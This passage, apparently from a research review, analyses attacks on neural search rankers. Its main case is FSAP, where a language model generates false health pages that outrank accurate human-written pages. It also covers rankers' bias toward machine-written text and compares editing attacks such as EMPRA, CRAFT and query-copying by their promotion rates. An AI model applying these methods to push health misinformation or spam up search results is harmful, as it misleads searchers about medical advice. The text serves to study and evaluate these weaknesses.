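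The link between query and document probably also matters more in FSAP, because the examples are consistently wrong rather than randomly wrong. Min and colleagues note a later finding that swapping labels for their opposites lowers accuracy substantially, which suggests that models detect a consistent reversal. Bigelow and colleagues permuted the labels in a set of financial sentences, so that the chat model they tested had to learn the new meanings from the examples, and its accuracy rose along a similar S-shaped curve. The Stanford post describes an even odder case, in which GPT-3 learned to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Models can evidently follow examples that contradict their own knowledge, at least on simple tasks, as FSAP-InterQ requires.

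### How many examples are enough?

Bigdeli and colleagues tested FSAP-InterQ with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 examples, on both years' topics and with four rankers. MHDR rose between one and five examples, then levelled off with small fluctuations. On the 2021 topics, it settled at about 94% to 98% for all four rankers. They concluded that five examples are generally enough for near-optimal performance, although their main experiments used three. They could not run the same test on FSAP-IntraQ because many queries had too few harmful pages.

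Other studies have found similar plateaus. Min and colleagues found that four examples helped a great deal and that using more than eight added little. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, finds no consistent gain from using eight examples instead of four.

The plateau in FSAP may simply be because MHDR can't exceed 100%. Once a document outranks 95% of the helpful pages, its MHDR has little room to rise. Five examples may be enough to reach the top of this scale, but more might still change the text in other ways, such as making the documents argue the false position more often or look more suspicious to a detector. The experiment measured only MHDR, so it can't show either change.

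The rise from one example to five is better evidence that the examples have an effect. But each added example makes the prompt longer, repeats the layout, and brings in another topic, another credible health page and another falsehood. Any of these could explain the rise. The series also starts at one example, so it doesn't show the effect of the first.

### What do the examples contribute?

The missing comparison matters because examples often do little to improve newer models' performance. *FewMMBench* finds that examples barely help models trained to follow instructions, and sometimes hurt, while models without that training gain much more. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), three examples increased the share of acceptable answers for 12 of 20 instruction-trained models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that strong models gain little or nothing from examples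 on mathematics problems, even when the examples are good. FSAP ran on GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which also follow instructions. But all three studies used tasks with right answers or strict output rules. Examples may be more useful for conveying an article's style, which is hard to describe in an instruction.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, show how to compare the two on one scale. They define the value of a task description as the number of extra examples that would reduce a model's error by the same amount. Their task was linear regression, in which a model has to infer a hidden list of d numbers from noisy data. For an ideal Bayesian predictor that otherwise knows little about the task, a reliable description is worth about

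c + d + 1

examples before the predictor has seen any, where c measures how precisely the description pins the numbers down. With d = 5 and c = 100, this comes to about 106 examples. If the description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task, its value drops to about 4.7, because nothing yet shows whether to trust it.

Descriptions and examples can also complement each other. A description that covered only three of the five numbers was as useful as 3.2 examples at the start and 44 after the predictor had seen 100, because the examples filled in what it left out. Writing an article is very different from linear regression, and the real language models in the study underused very specific descriptions unless they could reason first. But the result suggests why the effect of examples is hard to interpret alone. A sentence that names the false position might replace many harmful pages,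 or it might leave out the style that those pages would show.

Bigdeli and colleagues include no version of the FSAP prompt without examples and none with harmless examples. Three comparisons, each keeping the rest of the prompt the same, would separate the possible explanations:

| In place of the harmful examples | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No examples | Whether the examples add anything to the rest of the prompt |
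| Accurate, credible pages | Whether the examples have to be false |
| Harmful pages paired with the wrong queries | Whether the model uses the link between a query and its answer |

If prompts with accurate pages produced documents that ranked just as high but gave correct advice, then the falsehood in the examples would determine what a document argues, and something else would explain its rank. Controls like this are not hard to run. McGuffie and Newhouse, and later Perez and colleagues, compared prompts with and without examples.

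The closest thing to a control in the FSAP study is the Liar attack, a prompt that states the false position and contains no examples. Its documents ranked about as high as FSAP's, so a model doesn't need harmful examples to write a false page that outranks accurate ones. But because the Liar prompt both removes the examples and adds a stated position, the comparison doesn't measure how much examples would help a model that had already been told what to argue.

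## Do the generated documents outrank accurate ones, and why?

In tests by Bigdeli and colleagues, an FSAP-InterQ document outranked an average of about nine in ten accurate human-written documents on the same question. The accurate documents came from small pools of pages that TREC assessors had judged, and how strong this evidence is depends on which pages were in those pools.

### The competing pages

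The 46 questions in the 2020 track follow the pattern "Can X Y COVID-19?", where X is a treatment and Y is a verb such as "cure" or "worsen". NIST's *Proceedings* gives the example "Can gargling salt water prevent COVID-19?" The pages are news articles from the first four months of 2020. The 2021 questions cover other medical conditions, and their pages come from an April 2019 crawl of more than a billion English web pages. Both collections predate GPT-3, so people wrote almost all the pages.

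TREC (2020) told its assessors that a false page could count as useful, because searchers often fail to recognise misinformation. The assessors judged credibility by the author's qualifications, the publisher and the references, among other things.

The preference codes for 2020 ran from −2 to 4. Bigdeli and colleagues took pages with code 4 (useful, correct and credible) as helpful, and pages with code −2 (useful and credible but incorrect) as harmful. The 2021 scale is finer, because assessors rated credibility on three levels. Clarke and colleagues ranked credibility above usefulness when they ordered the codes:

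| Code in 2021 | Position of the page | Credibility | Role in the FSAP pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Correct | Excellent | Helpful |
| 9 or 10 | Correct | Good | Helpful |
| 7 or 8 | Correct | Low or not judged | Left out |
| 1 to 6 | Neutral or not judged | Any | Left out |
| 0 | Not judged, as the page is not useful | Not judged | Left out |
| −1 | Incorrect | Low or not judged | Left out |
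| −2 | Incorrect | Good | Harmful |
| −3 | Incorrect | Excellent | Harmful |

The pools cover the 22 topics from 2020 and the 27 from 2021 that had pages of both kinds, with at most ten of each kind per topic.

Each FSAP variant produced 422 documents over the two years. These cover only 49 topics, and documents on the same topic face the same competitors, so the effective sample is smaller than 422. GPT-4o generated the documents for the main experiment, and a publicly downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14.8 billion parameters generated those for a later repeat of FSAP-InterQ.

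Four rankers scored the pages. MonoBERT and MonoT5 are cross-encoders that were trained on queries with labelled relevant passages. The other two, text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small, are general-purpose OpenAI embedding models used as bi-encoders, with no special training for this task. Each ranker received the topic's keywords together with its full question, such as "put ice on a burn" and "Should I apply ice to a burn?".

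Many web pages are too long for a ranker to read at once. The researchers therefore cut each one into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a new chunk starting every 256 tokens. A page's score was the score of its best chunk:

R(q, d) = max s(q, c), over all chunks c of d

### What does a high MHDR mean?

MHDR is the average of each generated document's help-defeat rate:

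help-defeat rate = (helpful pages that score lower) / (all helpful pages for the query)

Suppose the helpful pages for a question score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two generated documents score 0.85 and 0.95. The first outranks three of the four helpful pages, a rate of 75%, and the second outranks all four, a rate of 100%. The MHDR is the mean of these two rates, 87.5%.

Only one of the two documents outranks every helpful page, which is the formal goal, so the success rate is 50%. Success rates can differ widely at the same MHDR.

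It does put a limit on the number of failures, however. No topic had more than ten helpful pages, so a document that misses the goal loses to at least one page in ten, and its rate is 90% at most. It follows that

share of documents that meet the goal ≥ 1 − 10 × (1 − MHDR)

If the MHDR is 97%, at least 70% of the documents must have outranked every helpful page. If it is 90% or lower, possibly none of them did. For comparison, a document that ranked about as high as a typical helpful page would have an MHDR of about 50%.

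### Results by writer and ranker

The table shows the results that Bigdeli and colleagues quote for FSAP-InterQ. The last column applies the formula above to them.

| Writer | Topics | MHDR | Documents that outranked every helpful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2020 | 96.4% at best, with text-embedding-3-small | At least 64% |
| GPT-4o | 2021 | 97.2% at best, with MonoT5 | At least 72% |
| DeepSeek | 2020 | Above 94.9% with every ranker | At least 49% |
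| DeepSeek | 2021 | 93.4% to 99.6%, depending on the ranker | At least 34% to 96% |

The researchers report two different averages over the rankers for GPT-4o's FSAP-InterQ documents, 90% in one passage and 93.2% in another. If 93.2% is correct, between 32% and 93.2% of the documents met the formal goal. The researchers also describe FSAP-IntraQ as consistently strong, but they plot its results in a chart without giving the values.

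The peaks come from a bi-encoder for 2020 and a cross-encoder for 2021, so the weakness isn't limited to one kind of ranker. Exploiting it doesn't require a large commercial model either. DeepSeek's lowest result for 2020 is close to GPT-4o's highest, and its best result for 2021 is higher than GPT-4o's. Bigdeli and colleagues still conclude that GPT-4o is the more effective model on MHDR, but these figures do little to support that conclusion.

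### Why would a newly written page rank so high?

Rankers score relevance, so a false page doesn't necessarily rank lower for being false. In the 2021 track, a group from Bauhaus University in Weimar submitted a ranking from a standard version of MonoT5, one of the four rankers in the FSAP experiment. That ranking's compatibility was 0.128 with the helpful ordering and 0.145 with the harmful one, almost the same as the group's BM25 ranking, at 0.122 and 0.145. Of the 41 fully automatic rankings in the track, 19 matched the harmful ordering better than the helpful one.

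The rankers also lack much of the information that made the helpful pages credible to assessors. An assessor could weigh the reputation of a hospital's website, but a ranker receives only 512 tokens of text, which may not mention the hospital.

But if rankers only ignored truth and credibility, false pages would rank about as well as accurate ones, with an MHDR of around 50%. Something else must be raising the MHDR above 90%.

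The generated documents most likely outrank accurate ones because the model writes each page for the exact query. Human authors wrote for other purposes and never saw the TREC questions. A general first-aid page can count as helpful if it has one line advising against ice on burns, whereas a page the model writes about ice and burns will probably stay on that subject throughout.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models*, the version of the FSAP paper submitted for review, illustrates the difference with the question of whether the pneumococcal vaccine prevents COVID-19. An accurate human-written page covers two vaccines in the same sentence and refers to "the new coronavirus". The generated page discusses only the vaccine in the question and, like the question, uses the name COVID-19. The disease didn't have that name until February 2020, so the earliest news articles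 in the collection can't contain it. Neural rankers can match different words for the same thing, but an exact match is still likely to help.

Results from other methods support the same conclusion. The Liar attack also generates a new page for the query, and its documents ranked about as high as FSAP's. When GPT-4o only reworded an existing harmful page, the reworded page often outranked fewer than half of the helpful pages.

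Scoring a page by its best chunk is another possible cause, but its effect is less clear. An attacker needs only one passage that matches the query well, whatever the rest of the page contains. However, long pages have more chances to match, since a page of 2,000 tokens has seven chunks and a page of 500 tokens has only one. If the generated documents are shorter than the web pages, as seems likely, this scoring rule may help the accurate pages more.

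Generated documents may also owe part of their advantage to cleaner text, since they have no stray menus or broken lines. The human-written pages in the 2021 collection come from the uncleaned version of a web crawl, which Clarke and colleagues chose because the cleaned version had lost section headers and other important material. They suggest that assessors may have worked more slowly that year partly because the extracted text was hard to read.

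### Do rankers favour machine-written text?

Source bias is a tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every document in two human-written collections, SciFact (abstracts of scientific papers) and NQ320K (Wikipedia pages). They didn't give the model the queries, so it couldn't tailor the text to them.

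To check that the rewriting had kept the meaning, annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. A majority judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. The annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, but the comparisons required little judgement because the rewriting mostly changed some of the vocabulary.

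The researchers then mixed the two versions together and had several models rank them. They measured the bias as

relative Δ = (human − machine) / (average of the two) × 100%

where "human" and "machine" are the ranking scores for each source. A negative value means that the machine-written versions ranked higher. At rank one on SciFact, the scores are simply the share of queries for which a relevant document from that source came first:

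| Model | Relevant human version first | Relevant machine version first | Relative Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% | +23.9% |
| Contriever (bi-encoder) | 24.0% | 31.0% | −25.5% |
| ANCE (bi-encoder) | 15.3% | 24.7% | −47.0% |
| MiniLM (re-ranker) | 21.3% | 32.7% | −42.2% |
| MonoT5 (re-ranker) | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67.3% |

For the remaining queries, an irrelevant document came first. MonoT5 had the strongest bias in this comparison and ranked the machine version first twice as often as the human version. Its bias was much smaller over the top five results, at −11.0%.

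BM25 tended to show the opposite preference here, but showed none at rank one when ChatGPT did the rewriting. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes the preferences of such word-matching methods as varied.

### Where the bias comes from

Dai and colleagues suggested that rankers and language models have similar designs, and that machine-written text has a more focused meaning and is more predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each word. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Perplexity Trap*, claiming that retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity.

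Xion and Nejdl (2026) have since argued, in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, that the bias comes from training. They reproduced the original result and pointed out that all the neural retrievers behind it had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. They then tested models before and after this training. Before it, Contriever preferred human-written text, with a relative Δ at rank one of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on NQ320K. Afterward, it preferred LLM-generated text, with values of −25.5% and −22.6%.

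After training on human-written text from NQ320K, all four models in the study preferred human-written text on that collection, by 32.6% to 96.4%. Most of them preferred machine-written text after training on the Llama 2 versions instead.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. It compared how much of the top five results was human text and how much was machine text, giving more weight to higher ranks. All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. On a set of questions about COVID-19 research, machine text's weighted share of the top five was between 57% and 67%.

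General-purpose embedding models were less consistent. BCE leaned towards human text on 12 datasets, and GTE leaned towards machine text on 13.

Huang and colleagues also trained three further retrievers on MS MARCO. The retrievers favoured machine-written text in 16 of 42 combinations of model and dataset before this training, and in 38 afterwards. The preference persisted when the researchers lengthened the machine-written passages, which had often been shorter than the human-written ones.

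Training on MS MARCO sometimes weakened a model's preference for machine text, although both teams describe a consistent shift towards it. In Xion and Nejdl's tests, one model's relative Δ on SciFact went from −117.2% to −37.7%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Contriever's clear preference for machine text on one dataset almost disappeared. The training seems to move models towards a moderate preference for machine text, whether their initial preference was weaker or stronger than that.

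Some individual values are also unreliable. For example, a relative Δ of −75.9% in Xion and Nejdl's study comes from a model that ranked a relevant document first for only about 9 of the 300 queries with the human version and about 20 with the machine version.

Researchers still disagree about what retrieval models learn from MS MARCO. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, as does machine-generated text. A retrieval model could therefore learn to treat fluent text as relevant. But across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's score was between −0.021 and −0.033, so perplexity explains at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

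Xion and Nejdl tested more directly whether perplexity causes the bias. If it did, a retriever would usually favor the version to which it assigned lower perplexity. This happened about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on SciFact before MS MARCO training.

Perplexity may be just one sign of a broader difference between human and machine text. Huang and colleagues found that the average change in embedding from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one points in a similar direction to the change from a human-written version to a machine-written one. Removing the component along this direction from the embeddings reduced the bias toward machine-written text.

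Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) studied which documents retrievers favour regardless of the query in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*. Annotators label only some of the documents in a collection, and those they mark as relevant tend to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the document embeddings of three retrievers and found that all three had learned this preference. Relevant documents without these features were harder to find. A health article from a language model is typically a self-contained summary of a mainstream topic, so it would benefit from this preference whether its advice was right or wrong.

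### How much of FSAP's success could source bias explain?

Source bias probably contributes to the results for MonoBERT and MonoT5, whose standard versions were trained on MS MARCO, but it seems too weak to explain an MHDR above 90%. In Dai and colleagues' test, 67% of the relevant documents that MonoT5 ranked first were machine-written. Each had nearly the same content as its human-written counterpart, so even a slight preference could decide their order. The pages in the FSAP pools differ much more in content, so the same preference should change the order of fewer pairs.

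Source bias also doesn't explain the results with OpenAI's embedding models. FSAP documents ranked about as high with text-embedding-3-small as with MonoT5, yet the general-purpose embedding models in Huang and colleagues' study had no shared preference for machine-generated text. None of the source-bias experiments used OpenAI's models as rankers, so those models could still have their own bias.

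The reworded pages also weaken this explanation. GPT-4o wrote them too, so a general preference for machine-written text should have ranked them above the harmful pages they were based on, but they often ranked lower.

### The missing control

Bigdeli and colleagues did not test an accurate document written by the same model for the same query. Every generated document differs from the helpful pages in at least three ways: a model wrote it, it answers the exact query, and it is supposed to be false. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

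If accurate pages by GPT-4o also outranked 93% of the human-written helpful ones, the false claims would add nothing to the ranking. If the accurate pages ranked clearly lower, the false claims or the style of the harmful examples would be helping the attacker. A simpler test would be to rank the accurate and false pages directly against each other. Each kind would win about half the time if neither the false claims nor the style helped.

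The DeepSeek results come close to providing this control by accident. According to GPT-4o, only 31.1% of DeepSeek's FSAP-InterQ documents for 2020 argued the false position. Their MHDR was still above 94.9% with every ranker. Even if all the documents that argued the false position had outranked every helpful page, the others must have averaged more than 92%:

(94.9 − 31.1) / (100 − 31.1) = 92.6%

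Documents that did not argue the false position therefore also ranked extremely high. This doesn't fully replace the control, because some of them may have been neutral or unclear rather than accurate, and GPT-4o may have misjudged others. It is still good evidence that a generated page doesn't have to be false to outrank the human-written ones.

The control would also show how well the attack might work against newer pages. The helpful pages date from 2019 and 2020, before people could use language models to write health articles. Accurate pages that people now write with a model's help may have the same advantages as the generated false ones.

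## How does it compare with editing existing documents?

Most earlier attacks on neural rankers take an existing page and edit it to rank higher, whereas FSAP writes a new one. Bigdeli and colleagues compared FSAP with three simple kinds of editing, and FSAP's pages generally ranked higher. Researchers have built much stronger editing attacks, but tested them on different data and with a different goal.

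### Edits by a language model

GPT-4o edited pages from the TREC pools in three ways:

- In the rewriting attack, it reworked a harmful page to make it more deceptive, while keeping the page's position and main claims.
- In the paraphrasing attack, it changed the wording and style of a harmful page, which gives an attacker varied copies of one message.
- In the fact-inversion attack, it took a helpful page and reversed or corrupted the claims that bore on the query.

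Each attack produced one page for every helpful page in the pool, as FSAP did, and the same four rankers scored the results. Rewritten and paraphrased pages often had an MHDR below 50% and in many cases did worse than the original harmful pages. Inverted pages did better, with an MHDR of 59% to 72%, but FSAP-InterQ averaged at least 90%.

Bigdeli and colleagues see these results as a sign that surface-level changes achieve little. The purpose of the edits may matter just as much. The paper describes rewriting as a way to deceive and paraphrasing as a way to add variety, and neither was meant to raise a document's rank. Rewording a page can easily remove phrases it shared with the query.

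A language model can raise a page's rank when asked to. In their study of EMPRA, an attack that adds text to a page, Bigdeli and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to make short passages rank higher for a given query while keeping their content and structure. GPT-4 moved 65.0% of passages ranked 51–100 into the top ten, and 28.7% of those ranked 996–1000. The weak results in the FSAP experiment therefore apply to rewording for other purposes and don't show that language models edit badly.

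A baseline makes the fact inversion result easier to interpret. Suppose a topic has ten helpful pages and GPT-4o inverts each one. If inversion left every score unchanged, the copy of the top page would outrank the other nine originals, the next copy would outrank eight, and so on down to none, so the copies would outrank 45% of the originals on average. If every copy also narrowly beat its own original, the average would be 55%.

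For the pool sizes in the experiment, the two averages are about 44% and 56%. The reported 59% to 72% is higher than both, so if GPT-4o inverted each helpful page once, as the description suggests, the rankers must have scored some of the inverted pages as more relevant than the originals. GPT-4o may have stated the claims about the treatment more directly, or its wording may have raised the scores.

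### What the existing page prevents

An edited page keeps most of its original subject, structure and length. For example, reversing the one line about ice in a general first-aid page changes the advice but leaves a page that is mostly about other injuries.

In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) describe CRAFT, an attack that trains a language model to write a sentence to insert into a chosen passage. They sampled 200 cases in which the edited passage still missed its target rank. Half of these passages had started at ranks 51–100 and half at the bottom of a list of 1,000.

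Among the failures that started at the bottom, the most common problem was that the passage and the query were about different topics, which happened in 67 of 100 cases. One query was about the length of a day on Venus, and the chosen passage gave processing times, in days, for disability hearings. CRAFT added a sentence about Venus, but the rest of the passage was still about hearings. In another case, the passage used "straddle" to mean a gymnastics jump, but the added sentence explained the options trading strategy.

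The passages that started at ranks 51–100 were already closer to their queries. In 40 of 100 failures, the new sentence mostly repeated what the passage already covered, so it gave the ranker little more evidence of relevance. Sometimes the old text outweighed the addition, as when a personal story about drug withdrawal surrounded a single factual sentence about oxycodone.

A language model proposed and grouped these explanations, and the researchers didn't test them by changing the passages again. They are plausible, though, and most of the problems come from having to fit new text to old. FSAP avoids this difficulty because its pages contain no old text.

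Editing also has an advantage when the attack only adds text, because the page's claims stay in place. A page written from scratch may not support the false position, as happened with most of DeepSeek's pages for the 2020 topics.

### How ranking attacks change a page

In a ranking attack, the attacker edits a chosen document to raise its rank for a chosen query. The document might be an advertisement, a political text or a false health page. The attacker wants readers to see its existing message, so the edits must leave that message intact.

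The attacks below are all black-box, but they differ greatly in the access they need. Some use the gradients of a substitute ranker. Others score their edits with a generic ranker trained on public data, or submit edited versions to the target ranker and check how it ranks them.

**Changing words.** PRADA uses the gradient of a substitute ranking model to find the words that most affect a document's score, then replaces up to 20 of them with near-synonyms. It keeps a replacement only if the score improves. The document stays about the same length, but synonyms can shift its meaning, and they can make an unrelated page relevant only to a limited extent.

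Brittle-BERT and PAT put up to 12 trigger words at the start of a document. Brittle-BERT chooses them using the gradient of a substitute model, which often produces a string of unrelated words. PAT also uses a substitute model, but it adds constraints that favour fluent text and a natural link to what follows.

**Adding sentences.** IDEM uses BART, a fairly small language model, to write 500 short sentences that connect the document to the query. It then inserts the one with the best balance of relevance and fluency. EMPRA takes the embedding of a sentence in the document and moves it in small steps towards the query or the page that currently ranks first. It then turns the result back into text and tries the new sentence in different places in the document.

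IDEM and EMPRA can both use a generic ranker to judge relevance, so they don't need to imitate the target. An attacker using EMPRA does need to know which page ranks first, but can find this out with an ordinary search.

*Attack-in-the-Chain* (AttChain), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, has a language model edit an existing document over five rounds. In each round, the model picks several higher-ranked documents as guides and borrows key phrases from them. The attack then keeps the version that rises furthest. It allows more changes when the guide ranks far above the document, up to 25 words in total.

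AttChain needs no gradients, scores or trained substitute model, but it has to check the rank of every version it tries. It uses five guides in each of five rounds, so it may check up to 25 versions of a single document. Bigdeli and colleagues argue in the EMPRA study that an attacker would rarely have this much access to a real search system and would therefore need a substitute model.

Rewriting can also change the original message. The EMPRA study used another model to judge whether each edited passage still supported what the original stated. For passages that started at ranks 51–100, AttChain scored 75.5% when a good substitute guided it, while the four attacks that only insert text each scored at least 95.3%.

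**Training a model to edit.** CRAFT first has a language model write candidate sentences, inserts them into passages and checks how the target ranks the results. If none works well enough, the model tries again with the best ones as a guide. The researchers then train another model on the successes, and train it further on pairs of sentences in which one moved its passage into the top ten and the other didn't. This second round of training raised the share of passages that moved from ranks 51–100 into the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

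This requires many rankings from the target, since the researchers began with 1,000 queries and ten passages for each. Bigdeli and colleagues say the trained model needs no further access to the target, but their procedure for using it still retrieves the target's top results, has the target rank each edited version, and keeps the best. The results might well be weaker without that last step.

In one example from the CRAFT study, the query was about how to fill out an income tax return, and the chosen passage, at rank 72, was about the tax status of people who work for a religious congregation. IDEM moved it to rank 60, EMPRA to 25, AttChain to 17 and CRAFT to 4. CRAFT added a general sentence about filling out returns. A searcher would find the edited passage near the top, but it would still be mostly about congregations.

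### How far do edited documents rise?

The CRAFT study compares all seven attacks on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages. For each of 200 queries, BM25 picked 1,000 passages and MiniLM, a cross-encoder, re-ranked them. The attacks then tried to promote ten of these passages, five "easy" targets spread over ranks 51–100 and five "hard" targets at ranks 996–1000.

The table shows the percentage of targets that reached the top ten. The last two columns show the results for the same edited passages with RankZephyr, a language model with about seven billion parameters that reads several passages together and ranks them.

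| Attack | MiniLM, easy | MiniLM, hard | RankZephyr, easy | RankZephyr, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| PAT | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| IDEM | 32.1 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| AttChain | 34.5 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 3.6 |
| EMPRA | 43.5 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| CRAFT, 32-billion-parameter model | 37.0 | 15.3 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
| CRAFT, 70-billion-parameter model | 44.5 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 5.6 |

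Adding or rewriting whole sentences worked much better than swapping words or adding triggers. PAT even moved the easy targets down by an average of 3.3 places. CRAFT's clearest lead is on hard targets, where its larger version promoted nearly twice as many passages as AttChain. Its one-point lead over EMPRA on easy targets is not statistically significant.

All these rates would probably be higher on a typical set of queries. While building their training data, the researchers found that for 125 of 1,000 queries, no edit met their standard for a strong promotion. They put all 125 into the test set, where they make up 62.5% of the queries. On the 2019 and 2020 queries of another TREC track, Deep Learning, CRAFT's larger version moved almost 80% of easy targets and more than half of hard ones into the top ten.

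CRAFT also had better access to the target's rankings than its rivals did. The EMPRA study, which covers the same TREC queries, ran each attack twice, once with a substitute ranker trained on the target's rankings for 6,837 queries and once with a generic ranker trained on different data. CRAFT learned from the target's own rankings, but the CRAFT study's figures for every rival except AttChain match the EMPRA runs with the generic ranker.

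With the substitute, EMPRA promoted 96.2% of the easy targets from 2019 and 66.9% of the hard ones. CRAFT promoted 79.5% and 56.9%. CRAFT's lead over EMPRA in the published comparison therefore doesn't show that CRAFT is stronger when both have good access.

### How much does access to the ranker matter?

The EMPRA study's results on 1,000 MS MARCO queries show the value of a good substitute. These are the percentages of easy targets that reached the top ten:

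| Attack | With a substitute trained on the target's rankings | With a generic ranker |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| PAT | 30.6 | 2.7 |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3 | 43.4 |
| AttChain | 78.2 | 44.2 |
| IDEM | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| EMPRA | 95.6 | 74.3 |

EMPRA's headline figure of almost 96% thus comes from a run with a substitute, though the method can work without one. With other generic rankers, it promoted 82.5% to 85.2% of the easy targets. It depends on the substitute less than Brittle-BERT does because it uses a ranker only to choose among texts it has already written.

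Two attacks in the study used no ranker. One instructed GPT-4 to raise a passage's rank and promoted 65.0% of the easy targets, about as many as IDEM did with a generic ranker. The other copied the query to the start of the passage and promoted 86.9%. Copying the query is an old spamming technique that is easy to notice, but only IDEM and EMPRA beat it on these targets, and only when they had the substitute.

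This last result fits the explanation that FSAP's pages rank high because the model writes them for the exact query. If just adding the query can lift most passages from below rank 50 into the top ten, an attacker can get pages ranked high without using the ranker to write them.

### Do language-model rankers resist these edits?

RankZephyr promoted far fewer of the edited passages than MiniLM did. For CRAFT's larger version, the top-ten rate fell from 44.5% to 19.0% on easy targets and from 22.2% to 5.6% on hard ones. Easy targets rose an average of 37.9 places, compared with 59.7 under MiniLM. Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that the language-model ranker is more robust.

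Part of the difference may come from the test's design. CRAFT trained on MiniLM's rankings and used them to choose its edits, so its sentences suit MiniLM best. They also transferred well to two other cross-encoders, with a top-ten rate of 43.1% on easy targets for both, compared with 27.6% for Qwen3-Embedding, an embedding model. The edits may therefore transfer less well to rankers that work differently from MiniLM, however robust those rankers are.

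AttChain provides some independent evidence, because it checks its edits against whichever ranker it is attacking. Liu and colleagues still found that a ranker trained to imitate ChatGPT's rankings was harder to fool than two conventional ones. Even so, CRAFT got about 41% of easy targets into RankZephyr's top ten on the Deep Learning queries from 2019 and 2020.

It is unclear whether a language-model ranker would resist FSAP in the same way, because Bigdeli and colleagues did not include one in the FSAP experiment. An edited passage often consists of one relevant sentence and a lot of unrelated text, which a language-model ranker could detect. A page from FSAP is on topic throughout, so checking for unrelated text might not lower its rank. In the experiment by Zahweh and colleagues, a language model ranked passages with a wrong answer in the top five even more often than a cross-encoder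 did.

### Attacks on the first stage of search

In all these tests, the target passage had already passed the first stage of search. Even the hard targets were in BM25's top 1,000.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this stage in *SentAttack*. They argue that candidate lists of 1,000 are unrealistic for systems that supply documents to a language model, which often retrieve only five to ten per query. Their attack needs only the system's top-ten lists, which it uses to train a substitute retriever. It then adds material from relevant documents to the chosen page and adjusts the wording using the substitute's gradients.

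The researchers report better results than earlier attacks on retrievers, especially for pages that start far down the ranking. But they do not require the edit to be inconspicuous, which makes their task easier than the one in EMPRA and CRAFT.

FSAP's experiment also didn't test whether a search system would retrieve the generated pages from a whole collection, because it placed them directly in small pools. It probably would, since their close match to the query should help with BM25 and embeddings too, but the MHDR doesn't measure this.

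### Why promotion rates can't be compared with MHDR

FSAP's MHDR of 90% or more for generated documents can't be compared directly with CRAFT's top-ten rate of 44.5% for edited ones, because promotion rates differ widely even between two tests of the same editing method. PRADA moved 1.2% of easy targets into the top ten in the CRAFT study and 69.3% in Liu and colleagues' test of AttChain. The AttChain test used whole web documents and lists of only 100, with easy targets between ranks 30 and 60, so a document had far fewer places to climb.

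The differences from the FSAP experiment are larger still:

| | FSAP experiment | CRAFT's test on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text | A new page, or an edited page from the pool | An existing passage with changes |
| Content | False health claims | Ordinary passages on many subjects |
| Competitors | Up to ten helpful pages | About 1,000 passages from BM25 |
| Measure | Share of helpful pages outranked | Share of targets that reach the top ten |

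An edited passage that climbs from rank 1,000 to rank 10 counts as a success in the CRAFT test, but its help-defeat rate is 0% if the nine passages still above it are the only accurate ones on the subject. Conversely, a generated page could outrank all ten helpful pages in its pool and still be far from the top in a full collection, below relevant pages that no assessor judged helpful.

CRAFT was also tested on passages that the ranker placed low for the query, often because they are about something else. The harmful pages in the TREC pools already discuss the right treatment and illness, so EMPRA or CRAFT might need to add very little to make such a page rank above the helpful ones.

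None of these papers compares FSAP directly with the specialised ranking attacks. The FSAP experiment includes neither PRADA nor EMPRA, and the CRAFT study cites FSAP without testing it. A fair comparison would apply EMPRA and CRAFT to the harmful TREC pages, rank the results against the same helpful pages used for FSAP, and report the MHDR for each method. It would also have to account for access to the ranker, because CRAFT learns from it and FSAP doesn't use it. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that FSAP beats simple edits by the same language model.

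### Who would edit, and who would generate?

Editing suits an attacker who wants people to see a particular page. For example, a company may want to promote the page where customers can buy its product, and an article about the product on another site would be worth less to it. An established page may also have links and a reputation that a new one lacks. However, the attacker must be able to change the page before the search system indexes it. This usually means owning the page, although Wei and colleagues point out that anyone can try to edit Wikipedia.

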